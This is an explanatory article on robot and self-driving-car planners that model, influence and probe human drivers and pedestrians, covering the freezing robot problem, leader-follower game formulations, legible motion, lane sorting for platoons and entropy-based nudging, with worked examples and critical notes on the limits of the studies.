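# Robot and self-driving-car planners that steer people into predictable behavior

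## Before 2016: people treated as moving obstacles

A motion planner is the software that chooses a robot's or self-driving car's next movements. For most of the field's history, planners treated nearby people as objects to avoid. From about 2016, some roboticists built planners that choose movements partly for their effect on people. For example, a car merging into a full lane might edge in so that the driver behind brakes, or a robot might act so that its human partner keeps doing a shared task in one way that the robot can easily anticipate.

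A planner that first forecasts where everyone else will be and then looks for free space will stop at the end of a highway ramp if the traffic beside the car has no gap long enough. Human drivers merge anyway, because somebody slows down for them. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) studied merges in which the gap is smaller than the merging car.

*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) reproduces the failure in a single planning step. A car stands at a junction while a faster vehicle approaches. When the planner assumed that the other vehicle would hold its speed, the car waited, and in packed traffic it could wait indefinitely. When the planner predicted that the other driver would slow down, with a cap on how hard it could expect that driver to brake, the car went ahead. *Interaction-Aware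 Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) points out that some drivers in the lane intend to yield and others intend to proceed. A car that gives way to all of them may never merge, but an overly aggressive one risks a crash with those who proceed.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists first met this problem among pedestrians. In the late 1990s the tour-guide robots RHINO and MINERVA drove among museum visitors in Bonn and Washington, and many similar projects followed. Nearly every such study before 2010 used a design that *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls "predict-then-act", in which the robot forecasts each person's path and then plans around the forecasts. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how this design fails, which they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex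 enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless evasive maneuvers, although a usable path typically exists.

Most researchers blamed the forecasts. A simple forecast assumes that a person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from some random acceleration. The region where that person might be grows with each time step, until the regions for all the people together cover the floor. So engineers built more precise models of individual walkers, or capped the uncertainty by hand.

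Trautman and Krause argued that neither remedy reaches the cause. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the reasoning. Write f_R for the robot's path, f_1 to f_n for the paths of n people, z for the observations so far, and c for a cost that adds up path length and collision penalties. A predict-then-act planner picks the f_R with the lowest expected cost:

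J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

If the planner knows every person's path exactly, the probability p collapses onto those paths, and J becomes the cost of moving the robot between them. The floor area is fixed, so each additional person uses up more of it and the best remaining path gets worse. Uncertainty only spreads people's predicted positions over more floor, so a real planner does no better than the perfectly informed one. Just a few people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap between them, and the robot must go all the way around even if they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, Trautman's robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

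The term p(f_1, …, f_n | z) does not contain f_R, so the forecast stays the same whatever the robot does. This is the weak point, because real walkers adjust to each other and make room.

Trautman considered two fixes. The first was to condition people's paths on the robot's own path, p(f | z, f_R), assuming that everyone gives way to the robot. He rejected it because a robot that assumes full control over the crowd would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. He and Krause instead modeled the robot as one more walker, in a joint distribution p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z). They multiplied the separate forecasts by a factor that stays near 1 while two paths are far apart and drops as they come close. Under this distribution, the likely paths bend around one another, and the robot follows its own path in the most likely joint outcome. If a person doesn't move aside, new observations outweigh the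 assumption of cooperation, and the robot steers around that person.

Trautman compared planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square meter, the most complete version of the cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation term behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These results strongly support modeling cooperation, but they come from one dining hall, and a pedestrian has more ways to step aside than a driver in a lane.

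But the argument does apply to roads. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that even perfect predictions of other vehicles are not enough in dense traffic, where standing still may be the only collision-free plan. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds that a car facing a lane with no gap has to identify which drivers are willing to slow down.

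Most self-driving-car planners of the mid-2010s had no means of steering people into predictable behavior. According to *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), planners usually treated other drivers as bounded disturbances, as vehicles that keep their current velocity, or as followers of one path from a known set. In 2020, Sadigh wrote in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry still commonly assumed that people act like moving obstacles.

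### The merge as a game

Putting the driver's reaction into the plan takes some vocabulary, most of it from control theory and game theory. The *state* x is everything about the scene that matters for the next moment: the position, heading and speed of both vehicles. An *action* u is what an agent does in one time step, here steering and acceleration. Both agents' actions move the state forward:

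x_next = f(x, u_R, u_H)

where R stands for the robot car and H for the human driver. A *reward function* scores outcomes for one agent, for instance progress along the road minus a penalty for near-collisions. Each agent has its own. The planner also needs a *human model*, a formula for what the driver will do in a given situation. In a predict-then-act planner the human model ignores u_R.

The table gives made-up rewards for the merge, with the car's reward first and the driver's second.

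| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves in | 5, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Car waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the action that maximizes an agent's reward, given the other agent's action. If the car moves in, the driver's best response is to brake, because losing a little time (−1) is better than a near-collision (−10). If the car waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed. A planner that forecasts "the driver holds speed" and treats that as fixed compares −10 for moving in with 0 for waiting, so the car waits. If the planner instead uses the driver's best response as its human model, it compares 5 with 0, and the car moves in.

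The second calculation treats the merge as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to an action first and a follower gives a best response to it. The car leads, and its planner solves one optimization inside another:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), where u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

R_R and R_H are the two agents' rewards added up over the next few seconds. In a fuller game, the driver would also try to influence the car, and the planner would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Sadigh objected that the fuller game would take too much computation and that people don't solve games in everyday tasks, so the driving planner she and her colleagues introduced in 2016 uses the leader-follower form.

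This brings back the option Trautman had rejected, a forecast of people that depends on the robot's own plan, but the follower now has a reward function and yields only when yielding gives it a higher reward. Whether the car is obnoxious depends a good deal on whether the planner has that reward function right. If the driver's −10 were −0.5, as for someone who minds a close call less than a delay, moving in would be the worst thing the car could do.

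No one can read a driver's reward function off directly, so researchers infer it from recorded driving. The technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Sadigh writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed, distance from the middle of the lane and closeness to other cars. She then assumes that drivers choose well but imperfectly, so that a sequence of actions becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises:

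P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

The denominator covers everything the driver could have done. The learning procedure searches for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable.

Weights learned this way describe the recorded drivers, and the driver in the next lane may be different. A planner can represent this uncertainty as a *belief*, a probability distribution over something it cannot observe. Suppose it assigns a 50 percent probability to the driver being attentive and 50 percent to the driver being distracted. When a car edges toward them, attentive drivers brake 90 percent of the time and distracted drivers 10 percent. If the car edges over and the driver brakes, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "attentive" to 90 percent. *Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is, and is zero when one possibility has a probability of 100 percent.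 In this example, it falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. If the car had not edged over, both kinds of driver would have held their speed, and the belief would not have changed.

### What counts as influence

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give the definition of influence that fits all the planners from 2016 onward. They start from a baseline in which robot and person each follow some policy, meaning a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

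1. The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its baseline policy.
2. The person follows a different policy from their own baseline when interacting with it.

Under a strict reading, both conditions could hold by coincidence. The paper's informal wording rules this out by requiring that the change in the person's behavior be what improves the robot's performance. The definition also applies only where each side's reward depends on what the other does, which excludes a car alone on the road.

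Neither condition mentions the person's reward. In the table above, the car that moves in gains 5 and the driver goes from 0 to −1, yet this is influence in the full sense. A car that hangs back so that another driver can go first may also qualify, and that driver saves time. In their own driving study, Sagheb and colleagues set the robot's reward to the negative of the participant's speed, minus a penalty for collisions, while participants earned points for making progress. Apart from avoiding collisions, their goals were opposed. So a report that a robot "successfully influenced" people doesn't establish whether those people were better or worse off, and readers have to check the reward functions to find out.

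A planner can also exert influence for quite different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the movements may look identical from outside.

- **Getting a person to do a particular thing.** The car moves over so that the driver will brake and open a gap. The braking itself is what the car needs.
- **Getting a person to reveal what they will do.** The car moves over slightly because attentive and distracted drivers react differently. The gain is a belief with lower entropy, and the car may well return to its lane afterwards.
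- **Getting a person to keep doing the same thing.** A robot that meets the same partner again and again acts so that the partner stays with one strategy, which the robot can then forecast.

The last aim can meet the second condition even though the person's behavior stays the same, because change is measured against what the person would have done under the robot's baseline policy. If the partner would otherwise have drifted to another strategy, keeping them on the current one counts as a change.

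### Legible motion

An older line of research worked on predictability from the other side, by making the robot easy for people to read. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had tended to run together. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion from which an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect to see. ("Predictable" here describes the robot. For the planners that influence people, it is the person who becomes predictable.)

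The two properties can conflict. Take a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. The predictable path is the direct one, but its first half fits either object. The legible path swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, and so gives away the goal early. To compute such a path, the planner models the observer as applying Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) · P(goal)

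It then searches for the path that makes the true goal as probable as possible, with extra weight on the opening stretch.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* with 18 people who filled tea orders alongside a robot. The robot reached for a colored cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Collaboration went more smoothly with legible motion than with predictable motion. Motion that only reached the cup without hitting anything did worst, and some participants thought the robot was trying to deceive them.

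Legible motion can also meet the two conditions for influence. If a clear reach gets the participant started sooner, and the robot's reward counts the team's time, then the robot has changed the participant's behavior and increased its reward. But the planner does this by maximizing the chance that the person understands the robot correctly, and the person decides what to do with the information. In the merge, a legible car would show as early as possible that it intends to enter the lane, while a car planning for influence would choose whichever movement makes braking the driver's best response, whether or not the driver can tell what the car is trying to do.

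## 2016–2018: a car that plans through the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) turned the leader-follower calculation into a working driving planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that the driver moved into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver went first. The optimization produced these maneuvers without hand-written rules for them or a model of signaling.

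Sadigh's 2017 thesis derives the planner in full. It starts from a game in which neither side knows what the other wants, then simplifies the game until a computer can solve it in close to real time.

### The two-player game

The state of the game has three parts:

s = (x, θ_R, θ_H)

Here x is the physical state, and θ_R and θ_H are the weights in the car's and driver's reward functions. Both agents observe x, but neither can observe the other's weights, so each has to estimate them from how the other moves. At every time step both choose an action, and the state changes without randomness, which Sadigh considered reasonable for a short encounter. The two reward functions share some terms, since both penalize crashes, but they are not identical.

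Solving this game means finding a Nash equilibrium, which takes too much computation to be practical even when each agent has only a few possible actions. Sadigh knew of no method for finding one when the actions are continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle.

A solution would also be hard to use. Even the made-up merge from earlier has two Nash equilibria: the car moves in and the driver brakes, or the car waits and the driver holds speed. In both, neither the car nor the driver would gain by being the only one to act differently. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, points out that games between agents with different rewards have many equilibria. Computing all of them still wouldn't show which one the driver was following. Since it was also doubtful that drivers solve games at all, there was little reason to do the computation.

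Dragan and her collaborators had already tried approximations that needed less computation, in settings other than driving. The simplest treats the person as a perfect teammate who shares the robot's reward. The robot computes one joint plan and carries out its own half. In an online study, 234 people worked with a robot avatar on route puzzles, where each pair had to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. People strayed from the joint plan almost immediately. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan after each target than when it kept to the original plan, and participants preferred the robot that recomputed.

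A later version accounted for shortsighted teammates. People taking an object from a robot tend to choose the grip that is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to put the object down. The robot can hold the object so that the comfortable grip is also a good one for putting it down. This makes the interaction an *underactuated system*, in which the controller commands some parts directly and affects the rest only through them. The robot commands its own arm, and the person's grip depends on what the arm does, much as a crane's load swings in response when the operator moves the trolley.

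On the road, a self-driving car doesn't share a reward with other drivers, because they have their own destinations. Sadigh and her colleagues kept the underactuated structure and gave the human driver a separate reward function.

### From the game to a leader and a follower

To simplify the problem, the researchers estimated the driver's weights beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning and treated them as known, rather than inferring them during the encounter. They used recordings of one person driving in a simulator among several autonomous cars on fixed routes. The weights represented how much that person cared about five features: distance to the road's edges, distance to the middle of the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car.

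Much of the modeled driver's response comes from the closeness feature, a bell-shaped penalty around the robot car. The penalty is stretched along the car's heading, so a driver loses more by being a few meters behind the car than a few meters to its side. When the robot car moves into the driver's lane, the penalty moves with it. The modeled driver can then keep going and take the penalty, or slow down and lose a little on the speed feature.

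The planner also simplifies the problem by planning only the next N time steps rather than the whole encounter. It carries out the first action, observes where everyone has ended up, and plans again. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*. It gives the car some protection against a bad prediction, since each new plan starts from the driver's actual position. But replanning doesn't correct the weights behind the prediction, so if they are wrong, every new plan still uses them.

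For the largest simplification, Sadigh first assumes that the driver guesses the car's next few movements from what it has done so far, then chooses the best response to that guess. This assumption alone removes the need for an equilibrium, because the driver no longer reasons about how the car will react. She then sets the driver's guess equal to the car's actual plan, arguing that people can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. The driver's actions u_H* now depend only on the current state and the car's plan u_R.

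That leaves the Stackelberg game from the merge example, with u_R and u_H as whole sequences of steering and acceleration. In control terms, the system is underactuated like the crane, but its dynamics take more computation to evaluate. The planner has to solve a second optimization problem to find out how the driver moves, instead of applying the laws of mechanics as it would for the crane's load.

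### The gradient of a best response

To improve a candidate plan, the planner needs to know how the car's total reward changes when the plan changes slightly. A change in u_R affects the reward directly, and also indirectly through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

The computer can work out two of these derivatives from the formula for R_R. The third, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, measures how the driver's best response changes when the car's plan changes. Because u_H* is the output of an optimization, it has no formula to differentiate.

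Sadigh gets around this by *implicit differentiation*. At the driver's best response, the driver's reward is at a peak, so its slope is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0

If the car alters its plan a little, the slope at the old response is no longer zero, and the driver has to shift until it is zero again. Differentiating the equation with respect to u_R gives the size of that shift:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = [∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · [−∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

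The left bracket is the curvature of the driver's reward. If the reward is sharply curved, the driver has firm preferences and adjusts little to the car. The right bracket gives how much the slope of that reward changes when the car's plan changes. Both are matrices because a plan of N steps contains 2N numbers, a steering value and an acceleration value for each step.

With one number on each side the calculation fits on paper. Suppose a robot car travels directly ahead of a driver, at speed r. The driver chooses a speed h, likes to travel at 30 meters per second, and dislikes a difference in speed from the car ahead:

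R_H = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)²

The slope with respect to h is −2(h − 30) − 2(h − r). It is zero at h = (30 + r)/2, so the driver settles halfway between 30 and the robot's speed. For the gradient formula, the second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, which gives (−4)⁻¹ · (−2) = 0.5. If the robot slows by one meter per second, the driver slows by half a meter per second. The expression for h gives the same 0.5 directly. The formula also works for the driving rewards, which yield no such expression.

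Now give the robot a reward that favors a slow driver. It scores highest when the driver travels at 20 and the robot itself at 30:

R_R = −(h − 20)² − 0.25(r − 30)²

Suppose both start at 30. The direct part of the gradient is zero because the robot is at its preferred speed, and the indirect part is −20 × 0.5 = −10. The total is negative, so the robot gains by slowing down. As it slows, the direct part rises to +5 and the indirect part rises to −5, so the two cancel at r = 20. The table shows the outcome at several speeds.

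| Robot's speed r | Driver's speed h | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | −100 | 0 |
| 25 | 27.5 | −62.5 | −12.5 |
| 20 | 25 | −50 | −50 |
| 15 | 22.5 | −62.5 | −112.5 |
| 10 | 20 | −100 | −200 |

The robot chooses r = 20, gets h = 25 and scores −50. It could bring the driver down to 20 by slowing to 10, but it would lose more reward from its own low speed than it would gain from the driver's. A planner that assumes the driver will stay at 30 treats the first term of its reward as fixed at −100. In its calculation, slowing down can only lower the score, so it keeps r = 30 and scores −100.

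In the last column, the driver drops from 0 to −50, so with these numbers the driver loses exactly what the robot gains. The 2016 planner's reward has no term for such a loss either.

Sadigh searched for the plan with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the gradient and estimates the curvature as it goes. Like any such method, it finds the best plan near its starting guess. If a driver could either brake or accelerate past the car, the gradient describes small changes to one of those responses but not a jump to the other.

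The nesting also slows planning. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) compared this human model with simpler ones in simulated driving and reported that planning with the nested model took about four times as long as planning against a naive forecast.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested whether real people respond as the formula predicts. The participants were two women and eight men, all licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals and watched the road from above on a two-dimensional display. The simulated cars followed simple physics, with steering, acceleration and friction.

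Each participant met the robot car in three scenarios. In every scenario, the control version of the car had an ordinary reward function that favored speed and penalized collisions. The experimental version had the same function plus a term, R_affect, that rewarded the car for having some effect on the participant.

In the slowing scenario, the two cars started in neighboring lanes, and R_affect was the negative of the participant's squared speed. The experimental car moved in front of the participant, who then braked. Participants' squared speed was significantly lower than with the control car (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001), and they had traveled a shorter distance along the road by the end.

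In the lane-change scenario, the robot car started ahead of the participant in the same lane. R_affect rewarded the car when the participant was to the left in one version and to the right in another. The car straddled two lanes, leaving one free. The reward term clearly affected where people drove (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). Participants drove further toward the side the reward favored than they did in the control runs.

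In the intersection scenario, the car earned a reward if the participant crossed first. Dragan says the car began to back up instead of just waiting, which made it safer for the other driver to go. Significantly more participants crossed first than in the control runs (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

The planner reverses the car purely to add distance. In its calculation, this takes the collision penalty out of the driver's path, so going ahead becomes the driver's best response. An observer might well read the reversing as politeness. The participants may have reacted to the extra room, or they may have understood a signal that nobody designed. The order in which the cars crossed doesn't show which.

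These large test statistics indicate that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they reveal little about how big the differences are. A better way to judge size is to compare participants with a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted. In the slowing scenario, participants slowed down as intended, but less than the simulated driver did. Sadigh attributes this gap to real users not acting exactly as the model would predict.

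The robot may still benefit if the driver responds only partially. In the speed example, if the driver slowed to 28 instead of 25, the robot would score −89, which is better than the −100 it would get by leaving the driver alone. If the driver didn't slow at all, the robot would score −125. Later researchers tried to guard against this risk.

Dragan writes that the robot earned significantly more reward than under a baseline that treats the person as an obstacle, whereas the thesis defines the two conditions by their reward functions. These descriptions are similar because, for a planner that takes the driver's path as fixed, R_affect is a constant, like the −100 in the speed example, so adding it would change nothing. But a control car that plans with the driver's response can still use that response to make progress or avoid a collision. The study therefore shows that the planner can produce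 an effect its designers ask for, but it is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary self-driving car would gain from modeling drivers' responses.

### Influence that nobody asked for

In all three scenarios, a designer wrote the effect on the driver into the reward function. The planner can also influence drivers without such a term. When Sadigh gave the car only the task of reaching its destination as quickly as possible, it still merged in front of a driver, because the driver could slow down to make room.

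The car's reward includes a collision penalty that depends on both its own position and the driver's. If the driver brakes during a merge, this penalty falls. The gradient's indirect term, which captures how the car's actions affect its reward through the driver's response, is therefore not zero, even though the reward function does not include the driver's speed. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports separately that a car that plans this way is more efficient than one that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle, and that it can also aim for specific effects, such as a lane change.

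A reviewer who wants to inspect or restrain such a car can find the line of code for R_affect and delete it. No separate line specifies the influence that results from a reward for speed, so removing that influence would mean changing the human model or adding a new penalty.

The results from the ten drivers all concern effects that the designers had rewarded, while the thesis demonstrates the efficiency-driven merge with a simulated driver. In 2020, Sadigh called the actions this approach produces "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The measurements of speed, lane position and crossing order are good evidence for "assertive" but not direct evidence about safety.

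### What the planner assumes about drivers

The car models every driver it meets with the same reward function, learned from a single person. Sadigh considered this unrealistic. Some drivers are more defensive than the model, and others are so aggressive that they wouldn't brake if the car merged in front of them. The same person may also drive differently from one minute to the next, for instance after glancing at a phone.

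The modeled driver also knows the car's exact plan in advance. Since u_H* is a response to the whole sequence u_R, the modeled driver can brake before the car starts to move over, if braking early increases the driver's reward. Real drivers have to see some sign of the move before they can react to it. This may explain part of the gap between the participants and the ideal driver, although the study didn't test this.

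The planner assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. This is plausible over a short horizon, because a person can guess what a car will do in the next moment or two. But a short horizon also keeps the planner from accounting for later benefits, such as the gap that would open further down the road if the car slowed now. Sadigh lists a longer horizon among the requirements for real roads. However, each added second makes it less believable that the driver knows the plan, so the two assumptions are hard to relax together.

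Finally, the modeled driver treats the car's plan as settled and so never tries to influence it. A real driver might speed up to close a gap, expecting the car to give way. Sadigh conceded that the model would fail in adversarial situations but argued that it was good enough for everyday driving. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) kept the assumption as a simplification, while *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) treated the response gradient, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, as approximately zero in its short-range planner.

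The planner also handles only one human driver, which Sadigh called a bigger limitation than the simplicity of the simulator. When several drivers react to the car and to one another, it isn't obvious who should count as following whom.

Some of these assumptions could be wrong without damaging the basic idea, which requires only that drivers react to what the car does. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), a more recent simulator study, supports that requirement. It used regression to estimate how drivers adjust their control of the vehicle, without assuming that they maximize a reward. The estimated rules depended on the autonomous car's behavior, and the paper concludes that changing that behavior can influence the driver. The rules take as input the car's state and a recent stretch of its path, so they describe drivers who react to what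 the car has just done, which requires less of them than knowing its plan.

### Rearranging traffic

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) used the same planner to increase the number of cars a road can carry. Autonomous cars take up less road when they coordinate and drive close together in a *platoon*. They can do this only when they are directly behind one another in a lane, and on a mixed road human drivers are often in between. The paper proposed having the autonomous cars influence those drivers to move.

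The possible gain follows from a short calculation. Let L be the length of a car, h the normal gap in front of it, and h̄ the smaller gap between two autonomous cars in a platoon. (The h here is a distance, unrelated to the speed in the earlier example.) Suppose a fraction α of the cars are autonomous and the order is random. A car and the one ahead of it are both autonomous with probability α², so the average length of road per car is:

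α² · h̄ + (1 − α²) · h + L

If all the autonomous cars in the lane travel together, nearly every one of them can use the small gap, and the average becomes:

α · h̄ + (1 − α) · h + L

Lazar and colleagues give a car length of L = 4, a normal gap of h = 30 and a platoon gap of h̄ = 11 as realistic values. With half the cars autonomous, a random order needs 29.25 units of road per car and the sorted order needs 24.5, so the same road holds about 19 percent more cars. Sorting adds at most about 20 percent, whatever the autonomous share α. With other lengths and gaps it could add more, but never more than double the capacity, and reaching that limit would require cars of zero length and platoons with no gaps.

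On a road with several lanes, part of this gain comes from sorting cars by lane. Lazar and colleagues prove that the best lane assignment for randomly ordered cars has at most one lane that mixes autonomous and human-driven cars. Reordering the cars within that lane adds less. For two lanes and the same lengths, their formula gives at most about 9 percent on top of the best assignment.

The autonomous cars first change lanes themselves, using the planner to merge into small gaps because it predicts that the drivers behind will slow down. Next, they clear human drivers from the lanes meant for autonomous cars. Each autonomous car with a human driver behind it pairs with that driver and slows down until the driver loses patience and moves one lane to the right. In the mixed lane, the autonomous cars then swap places or lead human drivers out of the way until the autonomous cars can form platoons.

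Slowing down in front of someone resembles the lane-change scenario in the driving study, but the aim here is to increase the road's capacity, which benefits drivers in general. Under a standard congestion formula, delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic volume to capacity, so a 20 percent rise in capacity cuts the delay from congestion by about half. The capacity calculation does not count the burden on the particular drivers whom the cars hold up and push out of a lane.

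Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 cars on a two-lane road for 200 time steps, varying the share of autonomous cars and having each one plan five steps ahead. In almost every run, capacity ended up between the level for an unsorted road and the calculated maximum. A few runs exceeded the maximum because the formula includes the empty road in front of the leading cars, which matters with only 20 cars. Capacity came closer to the maximum when few cars were autonomous and stayed nearer the unsorted level when many were. The researchers attribute this to each autonomous car planning around only one human driver and treating all other vehicles' actions as fixed. Even with this simplification, the simulations ran on a computing cluster and used up to 36 gigabytes of memory.

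The 20 percent figure is a calculated ceiling, and the cars' gains in simulation were mostly smaller. The human drivers were also simulated. They maximized reward functions from the 2016 work, so they gave way much as the planner expected, whereas the real participants in Sadigh's slowing scenario had responded less than the model predicted. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that differences among real drivers could greatly affect how well the method works.

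## From 2016: nudging people to find out what they will do

The 2016 driving planner gave every driver the same reward function, so it would merge in front of someone looking at a phone as readily as in front of someone watching the road. Human drivers who are unsure about the car beside them often drift slightly toward its lane to see how it reacts. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that does the same. It treats the driver's style as unknown and chooses its movements partly to learn that style from the driver's reaction. Sadigh gives a fuller account in the fourth chapter of her thesis.

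### A bonus for lower entropy

The hidden quantity is θ, the set of weights in the driver's reward function. The car keeps a belief b over a few candidate values of θ and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the driver acts:

b_next(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The likelihood on the right comes from the exponential formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, with one version for each candidate style. It depends on u_R, so the car's action affects how much the car can learn.

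Planning with a hidden quantity like this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. An exact solution would account for everything the car might learn and how it could use that knowledge, which takes too much computation when speed and steering are continuous. Earlier systems therefore planned with their current belief and updated it afterwards from whatever the person did. This took little computation, but the systems never acted in order to learn.

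Sadigh's shortcut is to add a bonus to the car's ordinary reward r_R:

r = r_R(x, u_R, u_H, b) + λ · [H(b) − H(b_next)]

H(b) is the entropy of the belief, and λ is a weight that the researchers chose by trial. When the planner adds up the bonuses over its horizon, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the current entropy minus the final entropy. The planner therefore looks for the plan with the lowest expected final entropy.

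To evaluate a candidate plan, the planner computes the driver's best response for each style and updates the belief as if it had seen that response. It then averages the results across styles, weighted by the current belief. As in the earlier planner, the gradient runs through the driver's best response. The planner repeats these steps for each style, so a short list of styles keeps the computation manageable. The study used two styles, attentive and distracted.

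Sadigh and colleagues learned one generic driver model from recordings, then made a distracted version by manually lowering the weight on collision avoidance. While the cars are far apart, the collision penalty is close to zero and the two modeled drivers do almost the same thing. Their behavior differs only when the penalty is large enough to matter, so a planner designed to reduce entropy nudges the driver by moving the car closer. On a highway, the car drifts toward the driver's lane, or brakes if the driver is behind it. At a junction, staying put reveals little about the driver. If the car inches forward, an attentive driver slows down and a distracted one doesn't.

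The car's probe depends on what it is trying to find out. In another simulation, Sadigh had the car find out whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. The car slowed and shifted away, because only a driver who wanted the lane would start moving into the space. The driver completed the merge sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

The model represents a distracted driver as one who cares less about crashing, so its belief about the driver can't distinguish someone who hasn't seen the car from someone who has seen it and won't give way.

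### What a nudge is worth

The earlier driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. If distracted drivers brake for a nudge with probability 0.2, and attentive drivers still brake with probability 0.9, the driver will brake 55 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, braking raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent, and lowers the entropy to 0.68 bits. If the driver doesn't brake, that probability drops to 11 percent and the entropy to 0.50 bits. The expected entropy after the nudge is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits.

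If the car stays in its lane, attentive drivers keep their speed with probability 0.90 and distracted drivers with probability 0.85. The estimated probability that the driver is attentive starts at 50 percent, then rises to 51 percent if the driver keeps their speed or falls to 40 percent if they change it. The expected information gain is about 0.004 bits, roughly a hundredth of the gain from nudging.

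Nudging lowers the car's ordinary reward because it takes the car off center and closer to another vehicle. If the loss is 2 units, the car nudges only when λ is above about 5, which makes the bonus larger than the loss.

An exact POMDP solution would give the nudge a different value. In the earlier made-up merge, moving in scores 5 for the car if the driver brakes and −10 if the driver holds speed, and waiting scores 0. Assume drivers of each style react to the full merge with the same probabilities as to the nudge. Without a nudge, moving in scores 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.75 on average, so the car waits. If the car nudges and the driver brakes, the chance of the driver braking for the merge rises to 77 percent, and moving in scores about 1.6 on average. That happens 55 percent of the time, so the nudge is worth about 0.9 before subtracting any penalty for nudging.

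If the car has no reason to change lanes, the information is no use to it, but the entropy bonus is 0.40λ either way. Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that their method gives better estimates of the driver, and they listed how to balance learning with acting on what is learned as an unsolved problem.

### Eight drivers and a phone game

The experiments covered three situations: drifting toward a driver's lane, braking in front of a driver, and inching into a junction. In each, the researchers compared the probing car with a passive one that had no information bonus and updated its belief from whatever it observed.

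With simulated drivers, the probing car estimated whether a driver was attentive more accurately than the passive car in every situation. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, and vice versa. The test was easy because the simulated drivers followed the same formulas that the car used to interpret them.

Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, then drove in the same kind of simulator as the ten earlier participants. Each person encountered both cars in two conditions. In the attentive condition, they were told to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in the distracted condition, to play a game on a phone. The experiment measured the probability that the car assigned to "attentive" over the course of the drive.

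Averaged over both cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages include the passive car's poorer estimates, so they understate how well probing worked. The probing car's estimate was higher than the passive car's when the driver was attentive and lower when the driver was distracted (interaction F = 1444.8, with p < 0.0001 for every pairwise comparison). An F statistic that large from eight people presumably reflects the many time steps in each drive. The result is convincing for these participants, but they were all young, and playing a phone game is a very clear case of distraction.

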